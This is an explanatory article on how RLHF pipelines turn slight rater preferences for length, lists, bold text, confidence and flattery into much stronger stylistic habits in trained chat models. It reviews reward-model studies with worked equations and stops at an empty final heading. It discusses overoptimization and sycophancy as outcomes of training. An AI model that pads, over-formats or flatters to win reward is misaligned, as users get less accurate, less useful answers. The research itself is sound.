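# How policy optimization amplifies small stylistic biases in preference labels

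## How raters' choices become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these picks, fit a second model to predict them, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT in 2022, and many leading chat models since then have used some version of it.

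When two answers are equally good, raters tend to prefer the one that is longer, has bold headings, or sounds more confident. This preference is often slight, but the steps between the raters' choices and the finished model can amplify it, so that the model writes much longer or more heavily formatted answers than the preference would seem to justify.

Suppose someone asks a chat model how long to boil an egg. Answer A says in one sentence that it takes about six minutes for a runny yolk and ten for a firm one. Answer B gives the same times in a bulleted list. A rater picks B, and that choice is recorded as a preference label. The bulleted list is a stylistic trait, a feature of how an answer is written that is separate from whether it is right or useful. If 60% of raters pick the bulleted version when nothing else differs, the label tilt is 10 percentage points, the amount by which that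 share exceeds an even split.

Raters may have good reason to prefer a certain style. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert argues that style is bound up with the information itself and that people get real value from it. Someone standing at the stove, for example, may well find a recipe written as a list easier to read. The problem starts if a format that is mildly convenient in some answers appears in nearly all of them.

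### From choices to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models and the version of the pipeline that later work treats as standard. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking breaks up into pairs (nine answers make 36), and the dataset covered 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which is respectable for open-ended writing but also means that many pairs were close enough for something as minor as a bulleted list to settle the choice.

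A reward model turns such choices into scores. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model, swapping the final layer that predicts the next word for one that outputs the score. Nobody tells it what the score of the egg answer ought to be, since the data contain only choices, so the fitting needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

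$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r$ is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater chooses $y_1$. Rearranging the equation shows that the log-odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference between their scores.

$$\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

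For the egg question, the conversion from percentages to scores looks like this:

| Raters choosing the bulleted answer | Label tilt | Odds | Score difference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5 points | 1.22 to 1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 10 points | 1.50 to 1 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 20 points | 2.33 to 1 | 0.85 |

Close to an even split, each extra percentage point of preference adds about 0.04 to the difference.

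Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training software computes the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and adjusts the parameters to lower its average. If 60 raters chose the bulleted egg answer and 40 the plain one, the average loss on those hundred choices is lowest when the scores differ by 0.41. A bigger difference would fit the 60 choices better, but it would fit the 40 worse by more than enough to cancel the gain.

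Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change any predicted choice, so developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged zero. A real dataset also rarely contains a hundred verdicts on one pair, so the reward model has to generalize from single verdicts on many thousands of pairs, most of which differ in content as well as style. The quantity that matters for a trait is therefore the reward gap, which is the mean score of answers with the trait minus the mean score of answers without it.

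### From scores to a policy

The language model being trained is mathematically a probability distribution over answers, which is called a policy in reinforcement learning. Training starts from a reference policy, normally a model that has already been trained on example answers. When asked about the egg, the reference policy might write a bulleted list in 20% of samples and plain prose in the other 80%, so the base rate of the bulleted-list trait is 20%.

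Developers could simply look for the policy with the highest average reward. They almost always add a charge for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In words: draw prompts from the training set $D$, let the policy $\pi$ answer them, take the average reward, and subtract $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

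$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average, over answers from the trained policy, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. It is measured in nats and is zero if the policy has not changed. If training raises the share of bulleted egg answers from 20% to 50% and changes nothing else, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8), or about 0.22 nats.

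The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. For example, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses 0.05 in most of its reinforcement learning runs and 0.0325 with its larger reward models, on the reasoning that better reward models are harder to exploit. When $\beta$ is 0.05, moving from 20% to 50% bulleted answers incurs a penalty of 0.011 units of reward. With a reward gap of 0.41, the same move earns about 0.12, roughly eleven times the penalty, so the penalty does little to discourage the change in style.

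*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for penalizing a policy as it moves away from its starting model. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was fitted to, and an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Moving too far can lead to overoptimization, where the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

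The size of $\beta$ can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect on the objective as halving $\beta$. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which describes an early language-model version of the pipeline, rescaled the reward to have a variance of 1, so one unit of reward became one standard deviation instead of one unit of log-odds.

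### PPO, DPO and best-of-n sampling

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in most early RLHF work, optimizes the objective by trial and error. The policy writes an answer about the egg, the reward model scores it, and the software subtracts the KL penalty. An update then makes answers that did better than expected more likely and the rest less likely, and the cycle repeats. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Their method uses a clip to remove any incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion (20%, say) within one round of updates. On seven robotics tasks, the clipped version reached an average normalized score of 0.82, against −0.39 with neither clip nor penalty. But the clip limits change only relative to the previous round, so many small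 changes can add up over a long run. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model, and without sampling new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution of the objective above and turned it around, so that the reward appears as a function of the policy: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can apply straight to the preference pairs:

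$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

A DPO training step on the egg pair raises the bulleted answer's probability relative to the plain one's. DPO therefore still has a reward gap, but the gap is implicit in the policy's own probabilities, so there is no separate reward model whose output can be inspected.

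Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights. The model writes $n$ answers to the egg question, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With $n = 1$ this is the reference policy, and a larger $n$ increases both the reward and the drift from that policy. Researchers commonly give the drift as $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 0.64 for $n = 4$ and 1.84 for $n = 16$. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the gap between this formula and the true divergence has no upper limit.

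### What developers still use in 2026

Human choices are still an input to training. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) states that the company engages crowd workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but it does not explain how those selections enter training. This omission is typical. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book (published in print in July 2026), notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. Openly published training recipes provide more detail.

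Language models are now trained with rewards that a program can check as well as with preference rewards. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, software tests whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests, without a rater. Developers often combine the two kinds of reward. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 at large scale on checkable problems, then added a last stage that mixed checkable rewards with preference reward models.

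A more recent paper from Amazon, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes an eight-stage recipe that ends with RLHF. The recipe starts with rewards that are hard to game, so that the model spends less time optimizing the gameable ones, and the paper singles out the preference reward as the place "where the risk is real". That reward is still useful because no test suite can check whether a short story is good or whether the egg answer needs bullets. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a chat benchmark, from 38.6% to 53.0%.

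AI judges now do part of the raters' job. A language model can compare two answers and produce a preference label, or grade a single answer against a written list of criteria, as one does in the instruction-following stage of Rufus-Air. Human preferences can still influence these judges. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains one model to write the criteria and another to grade by them, and it rewards both for matching how people ranked pairs of answers. If those people favored bulleted lists, the training partly rewards the judge for favoring them too.

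### Tilt, gap and rate

Three different numbers can all pass for "the bias", and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The label tilt describes the raters. In the egg example it is 10 points, and anyone with the labels can measure it without training a model. The reward gap describes the reward model. A tilt of 10 points on otherwise identical answers corresponds to a gap of 0.41, but the gap a reward model learns may be larger or smaller, and it may also reflect real differences in quality if bulleted answers in the data happened to be better. The trait rate is the share of the trained policy's answers that have bullets. It starts at the base rate, here 20%.

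Policy optimization favors higher-scoring answers, so if a bulleted answer scores 0.41 higher, training pushes the model toward bullets every time the question comes up. Nothing in the objective holds the rate of bullets at 60% to match the raters' 60–40 split. How far the rate climbs depends on the base rate and $\beta$ as well as on the gap, so the same 10-point tilt could leave it near 20% or carry it close to 100%. Lambert describes verbosity, heavy formatting and flattery in chat models as biases of the preference data "amplified into policy behavior". The claim is that the trait rate can move much further than the label tilt would suggest.

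## How large the tilt in the labels is and where it comes from

Length is the easiest trait to check, because a program can count words. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer answer was preferred in three preference datasets. If length made no difference, this would happen half the time. The longer answer was preferred 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where people compared long answers to general questions, and 59.6% of the time on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where readers' upvotes determine which of two answers counts as preferred.

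The rule did best on RLCD (63.1%), a dataset with no raters. A program had a language model write both answers in each pair, used altered prompts to make one worse (for instance, by asking for unhelpful output), and recorded the other as preferred. The 63.1% therefore reflects how a model writes under those prompts and is not evidence about human taste.

Lists have a bigger advantage than length in at least one preference dataset, Skywork, which many of the best open reward models train on. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from it. When only one answer in a pair had list-style structure, that answer won 65.5% of the time; the equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. The paper attributes these choices to human annotators, but Skywork merges several older datasets, so the figures don't describe any single group of raters.

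| Dataset | Who or what made the choice | Trait | Share won by the answer with the trait | Label tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | Longer | 55.7% | 5.7 points |
| Stack Exchange | Readers' upvotes | Longer | 59.6% | 9.6 points |
| RLCD | The prompts that produced the answers | Longer | 63.1% | 13.1 points |
| Skywork sample | Mixed sources | List structure | 65.5% | 15.5 points |
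| Skywork sample | Mixed sources | Jargon | 54.4% | 4.4 points |

Ordinary users also tend to prefer longer answers. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Winning answers also contained more bold text and more lists.

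### How much of the tilt is style

These figures probably overstate the effect of style, because longer answers are sometimes better. If the longer answer were better in 56% of pairs and raters always chose the better answer, then always picking the longer answer would match their labels 56% of the time, even with no stylistic bias.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers compared legal documents that a language model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. They chose the higher-quality version 66.9% of the time, but the better versions were also longer. The researchers then regenerated the weaker versions to be longer than the better ones, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these reversed pairs. Assuming that extra length helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it, about 66% of the lawyers' original preference above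 chance is associated with length. If the effects of length and quality simply add, length counted for about twice as much as quality, and the lawyers would have leaned slightly toward the weaker document when it was longer.

Even this result does not separate style from substance. Yang and colleagues point out that good legal work covers edge cases and explains its reasoning, which adds length. A weaker document regenerated to be longer may have gained some substance too.

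A cleaner test uses counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ as nearly as possible in a single trait. Bharadwaj and colleagues built them by having a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the trait, then rewrite that version to remove it. Because the model rewrote both versions, the side effects of rewriting should not favor either. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait. Across the five traits (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the average correlation between having more of the trait and being preferred was −0.12, so people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions.

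The exaggeration was sometimes heavy, as in the paper's jargon example, where "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis". A rater could dislike that and still be swayed by milder jargon. Lists did better than the average suggests, since reward models strongly favored the list versions and human majorities disagreed with the models on only about 15% of pairs. So the 65.5% for structure in the Skywork sample probably includes a real liking for lists. The 54.4% for jargon may come more from other features of those answers.

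The overall win rate can also understate the tilt, because in many pairs one answer is plainly better and style doesn't affect the choice. If style can decide only three pairs in ten, raters choose the bulleted answer in 60% of those, and bulleted answers win half of the other seven on content, then bulleted answers win 53% of all pairs. The tilt is 3 points across the whole dataset but 10 points among the close pairs.

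An average of percentages can also mislead about the direction of the tilt. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) instead convert the choice probability for each mixed pair (one answer with the trait, one without) into log-odds before averaging. Suppose raters choose the bulleted version 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where the answer is a poem and bullets ruin it. The average share is 54%, which looks like a lean toward bullets. But the average log-odds are about −0.09, and in an ideal Bradley-Terry fit the log-odds determine the sign of the average reward gap.

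### AI judges

On most traits, AI judges show stronger stylistic preferences than people do. Zhang and colleagues compared human votes from Chatbot Arena with AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. The winning answers were 20% longer than the losing ones in Chatbot Arena and 36% longer in AlpacaEval. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, which the human voters did not. The two datasets contain different questions and answers, so the difference in judges explains only part of the gap in length.

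To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang and colleagues took answers that used a given format and removed it, making 200 pairs per format that were otherwise identical. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version 89.5% of the time and the list version about 76%, counting ties as half a win. No people judged these pairs, so these rates can't be compared with human ones.

Bharadwaj and colleagues showed the same pairs to people and to three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The AI judges chose the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges also differed widely from people on length and vagueness. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

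AI judges sometimes reverse human preferences rather than exaggerate them. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines VLFeedback, a dataset of answers about images with ratings from GPT-4V. Among pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 15%, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be", as the rejected ones. In the datasets that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) covers, human raters chose hedged text 8% less often than text with markers of confidence, and 9% less often than plain text. They also slightly preferred plain text to confident text, which suggests that they disliked doubt more than they liked certainty. However, hedges may be more appropriate when describing a blurry photograph than when answering a factual question.

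### Why more labels do not remove a lean

Raters also make mistakes that have nothing to do with style. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people made 75 comparisons, then repeated them three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 68% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a careless judgment as exactly that, a coin flip. If a share $\eta$ of judgments are careful, and a careful rater chooses the bulleted egg answer with probability $p$, the labels will show

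$$P(\text{bulleted wins}) = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $p$ at 60% and one judgment in five a careless coin flip, bullets win 58% of the time. Coin flips shrink a tilt toward zero, but on average they can't create or reverse one. The random variation they add also shrinks as labels accumulate. A share near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 independent labels and half a point with 10,000.

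A lean that raters share doesn't fade. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the arithmetic. If a fraction $f$ of the labels come from raters whose choice probability has shifted by $\delta$ in the same direction, the average probability becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability without the shift. If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 points, the average moves by 3 points. The number of labels appears nowhere in the formula, so a million labels settle on the same wrong value as a thousand, only more precisely.

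Such a lean is harder to detect when the raters work together. Raters at one vendor may share training, schedules and a supervisor, so their errors may be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard survey formula, the design effect, which equals $1 + (n-1)\rho$ for clusters of $n$ raters with correlation $\rho$. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters who each supply one label provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error rises from 1.6 points to about 7. An auditor would struggle to detect a 3-point lean in that data, but it would still be in the average that the reward model fits. The values of $n$ and $\rho$ are illustrative, since nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters.

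Agreement among raters can't rule out a length bias either, since raters who always picked the longer answer would agree on every pair and be consistent from day to day. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but they may still have shared a preference for length.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Confident wording has the best experimental support of the proposed causes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of each output, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. To estimate the true error rate, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

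The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, more of them in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in answers written in the default tone, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. This correlation can't show whether a confident tone raised the scores or good answers simply sounded confident. The study also collected scores from 1 to 5 rather than preference labels, so it measures the tilt in those labels only indirectly. Still, the researchers controlled the tone through an instruction, so the finding about missed errors is stronger than it would be from comparing answers that happened to differ in tone.

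Laziness doesn't adequately explain the tilt in the labels. Hosking and colleagues included some answers to the wrong question as an attention check, and crowdworkers marked them down more than 97% of the time. But the crowdworkers also rated these answers as less factual, even though a true statement is still true when it answers the wrong question. Their bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of factuality, which should have been separate. A good impression from confident prose could affect that judgment in the same way.

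Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals whether AI answers to short reasoning problems were correct. The fifteen answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and seven had a planted error in the conclusion. Participants caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, 31% in long ones and 25% in short ones. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, and the results don't suggest that errors get steadily harder to find as answers get longer. If raters favor long answers, this study gives little reason to think missed errors are the cause.

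### Time pressure, fatigue and pay

A rater can see bold headings at a glance but may have to look up a fact to check it, so a hurried rater might naturally go by the headings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the things that may push raters toward superficial features. It recommends realistic time allowances, reviews of unusually fast labels, and pay that does not penalize careful work. These precautions are sensible, but the paper does not present them as the result of an experiment on time limits.

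The lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, against 4.73 minutes to score a single document with a detailed rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of the speed may come from shortcuts such as favoring the longer document. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), by comparison, needed about seven minutes to rank two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. The lawyers' comparisons still recovered the intended quality order better than their rubric scores did, by a similar margin across subsets of the data with different annotation times.

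Logged times from other projects are inconclusive. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labeled the sentiment of tweets and sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9. They spent almost the same time on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on. This is evidence against the idea that speed ruins labels, but tweets are too short to skim much, and agreement would not reveal a bias all three shared. *ResponseRank* (2025) used logged times from 227 crowdworkers who compared chatbot answers, treating quick choices as a sign of strong preferences. The times were a poor guide to preference strength, possibly because they also included writing justifications and filling in other ratings.

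The link between hurried rating and a stronger tilt is an inference from the effort that fact-checking takes and the finding that raters miss errors in confident text. None of these studies varied raters' time, workload or pay and compared how often they chose the longer or better formatted answer.

Rater fatigue could either increase or reduce the tilt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that tiredness, boredom and the order of questions can make choices less reliable. Tired raters may pick at random, which moves the labels closer to an even split, or start judging by the number of bullet points, which moves them further from it. A company could only tell which is happening by measuring the tilt at different points in a shift.

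### What raters look for

Instructions may matter more than speed. In UltraFeedback, which also used GPT-4 as the judge, preferred answers were only 13% longer than rejected ones, compared with 36% in AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because UltraFeedback asked GPT-4 to rate instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and then averaged the four scores. Having to score truthfulness separately leaves a judge less room to reward bold text. The explanation is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, and the evidence comes from an AI judge rather than people.

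Detailed criteria can also discard useful information. When the lawyers scored documents against rubrics written by legal experts, the resulting order had an average correlation of only 0.15 with the intended order of quality, compared with 0.91 for simple comparisons. A rubric can therefore do badly at measuring the quality it was written to measure. The reversed pairs suggest that some of the advantage of simple comparisons came with length, so the figures do not show that unguided choices are two-thirds style and one-third substance.

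### Stress and self-agreement

Prolonged stress is a less familiar possible cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that it changes what raters find appealing, so that someone who has spent weeks reading distressing material comes to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together. The paper contains no data on whether this happens. Public evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, and it is unknown whether it applies to people who compare chatbot answers.

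The paper's hypothesis makes two testable predictions. Raters' preference for validating answers should grow with their total exposure to distressing material. Models trained on their labels should show the effect most clearly on prompts about loss, loneliness or crisis, and hardly at all on neutral requests for information. Testing the first prediction requires records that companies rarely release, such as which tasks each rater did and in what order, but outsiders can test the second on public models. The hypothesis would be weakened if raters' preferences stayed steady over time, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions.

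Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models favor agreement with the user more strongly when people label answers to their own prompts than when separate raters label them. Someone who writes a prompt containing a false belief probably holds that belief, so an answer that repeats it will look correct to them and one that corrects it will look wrong. A separate rater is less likely to share the belief. Agreement is more a matter of content than style, but a bias toward it may enter the labels in a similar way.

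They have not tested whether people who write a prompt differ from strangers in how often they prefer an answer that endorses a false belief. A difference could matter in Chatbot Arena, where the person who asks the question also casts the vote. A direct test would give both groups the same prompts and answers and compare their preferences.

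## What the reward model learns from a tilted dataset

A reward model that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce any tilt in them exactly. If raters choose the bulleted egg answer 55% of the time, the best-fitting score difference is 0.20, which corresponds to a 55% chance that raters will choose it.

Something similar holds for a large and varied dataset. Take every pair in which only one answer has bullets. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the bulleted answer won pair $i$ and 0 if it lost, and let $p_i$ be the reward model's predicted probability that it wins. Adding a small bonus $b$ to the score of every bulleted answer changes the total loss $L$ at the rate

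$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)$$

At the best fit this rate is zero, so the average predicted win rate for bulleted answers equals the share of pairs they actually won. A fully fitted reward model therefore can't predict more wins for bulleted answers in its training data than the raters gave them. But the equation constrains only the total, so the model can still attribute those wins to the wrong features and mispredict new answers.

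Most tests of reward models check which of two answers scores higher, but not how much higher. A reward model with a gap of exactly 0.20 would score the bulleted egg answer higher every time, even though only 55 raters in 100 would choose it. So if a reward model favors bullets in 90% of otherwise identical pairs, its gap could be too large, about right or too small.

### When style gets the credit for quality

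A list has visible markers in the text, while checking the boiling times takes knowledge. Suppose raters give the better answer an advantage of 2 in log-odds and give bullets an advantage of 0.20. Suppose also that the bulleted answer is the better one in 70% of the pairs where only one answer has bullets. Bulleted answers then win

$$0.7 \times \sigma(2.2) + 0.3 \times \sigma(-1.8) \approx 0.67$$

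of those pairs. A reward model that could detect bullets but not quality would fit the 67% with a gap of 0.72. Its predictions would match the labels, but only 0.20 of the gap reflects a liking for bullets. If a policy later added bullets to a mediocre answer, the reward would rise by 0.72, more than three times what the raters' taste justifies.

The gap grows when the style tends to accompany quality in the data and the model detects the style more easily than the quality. Poor judgment of quality doesn't enlarge the gap by itself. If the bulleted answer were better only half the time, bullets would win 52% of pairs and the fitted gap would shrink to 0.08.

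Researchers call this shortcut learning. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, describe length as one such confounder. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and used it to score 4,000 answers from a language model. The scores rose strongly with length. They also warn that a reward model can do almost perfectly on held-out test data while relying on the shortcut, because the test data contain it too.

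Collecting more labels of the same kind may not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions can explain the same comparisons, whatever the sample size. If every good answer about boiling eggs had bullets and every bad one lacked them, we could not tell from even a million labels whether raters cared about the bullets or the boiling times.

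### Scores that follow length

Singhal and colleagues measured how closely reward follows length. They trained reward models on three datasets, had a language model write eight answers to each prompt, and calculated the correlation between reward and length within each set of eight. Comparing answers to the same prompt matters because some questions need longer answers.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the labels | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
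|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The WebGPT reward model predicted human choices only about six points better than the rule "pick the longer answer". Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length, so length accounts for about half of their variance.

To compare the correlation with the labels, it helps to turn it into a percentage. If scores and lengths follow a joint bell curve with correlation $\rho$, the longer of two answers scores higher with probability

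$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

For WebGPT this is about 76%, compared with 55.7% in the labels. Some of that increase would occur even with a faithful reward model, because raters' choices vary randomly and a reward model's scores do not. The 76% is also a rough guide, because the eight answers came from a language model and not from the labeled pairs.

Singhal and colleagues then examined individual training pairs to find where the dependence on length came from. They trained each reward model for several passes through the data. After every pass except the first, they recorded its confidence in each pair, meaning the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. A large positive number means the model scored the preferred answer much higher, a large negative number means it scored the rejected answer much higher, and zero means it scored them equally.

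The models' confidence stayed close to zero on most pairs, which suggests that they had trouble learning from most of the data. When a model was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, whether its prediction was right or wrong. This pattern was clearest in WebGPT.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs may have an outsized influence on training, but their evidence is mixed. Length-biased pairs would be easy for any model that scored mostly by length, whatever made it score that way. When they retrained on the low-confidence data, roughly half of the total, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack Exchange but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. An uneven split in the labels isn't the whole explanation either, since the correlation was still 0.62 after they balanced the RLCD data by length.

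In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data and compared their choices with human choices on a test set. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The model built on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with them in 80.7% of those pairs, but in only 56.9% of the pairs where they had preferred the shorter answer. For the model built on Gemma2-9B, the rates were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second slightly below chance.

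These rates imply that the Qwen-based model chose the longer answer in about 65% of all test pairs and the Gemma-based model in about 69%. Both favored longer answers more than the people whose choices they were predicting, though here too the missing random variation accounts for some of the difference.

Zhao and colleagues also found that reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. With a reward model like this, padding a one-sentence answer about eggs would raise the reward more than padding an answer that already fills a page.

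### A few hundred consistent pairs

These datasets are all naturally tilted, so it is hard to tell what the reward model learned from which pairs. Zhang and colleagues instead created the bias themselves. They started from UltraFeedback, kept pairs in which one answer had scored clearly higher than the other, and removed every sample that contained the format under study. To make biased pairs, they stripped the format from answers that had it and labeled the formatted version as preferred.

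They added different amounts of these pairs to the filtered data and trained a reward model on each mixture, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then tested each reward model on the same pairs they had given GPT-4 Turbo, 200 for each format. The table shows how often the formatted version scored higher.

| Biased pairs added | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
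|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

At 0.70%, there were only a few hundred biased pairs. For lists, most of the effect had appeared by 0.14%, and ten times as much biased data added only eight points. For bold text, the large increase came between 0.35% and 0.70%. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is up to 3.5 points, so chance could explain the rise from 57.5% to 61.0% but not the rise to 88.0%.

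As Zhang and colleagues argue, this is evidence that less than 1% of the data can bias a reward model. But unlike an ordinary tilt, the biased pairs were perfectly consistent. The formatted version won every time, and the two answers differed in no other way, so no other feature could explain the label. The filtering had also removed all other examples of the format, so the added pairs provided all of the evidence about bold text or lists, even though they made up only 0.7% of the dataset.

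With a 55–45 split, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.20. With a 100–0 split, every increase in the gap improves the fit, so it grows until training stops. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a formatting rule from very few clean examples, but not that a mild, inconsistent preference would grow in the same way. Testing that would require biased pairs in which the formatted version wins only 55% of the time, mixed with ordinary pairs that also contain the format.

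Existing reward models offer some evidence about milder tilts. Zhang and colleagues also tested FsfairX, a reward model trained on 700,000 pairs from many open datasets. In those data, 2.15% of the preferred answers contained links, compared with 1.89% of the rejected ones. Exclamation marks were slightly less common in preferred answers (15.41%) than in rejected ones (15.93%). On pairs that were identical apart from one of these features, FsfairX scored the version with a link higher 64.5% of the time and the version with exclamation marks higher 28.5% of the time.

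The reward model's preferences lean in the same direction as the imbalances in its data, even though those imbalances are tiny. Two features are too few to establish a rule, and how often one version scores higher does not show how much higher it scores. Zhang and colleagues then trained policies against their deliberately biased reward models, and those policies used more of the favored formats.

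### Where reward models and people disagree

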